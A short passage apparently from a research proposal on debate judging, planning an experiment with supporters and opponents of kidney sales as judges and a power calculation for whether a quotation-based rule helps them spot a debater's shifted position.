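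The judges should include both supporters and opponents of kidney sales, and the shifts should appear on both sides, because judges may apply the rule more strictly to a debater they disagree with. The experiment would also need more judges than the fallacy part of the Brown study, where about 24% of the 76 readers named the side at fault. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 24% to 40%, each group would need about 130 judges reading debates with a real shift. If the rule mostly led judges to believe any charge that came with two quotations, it would do more harm than good.
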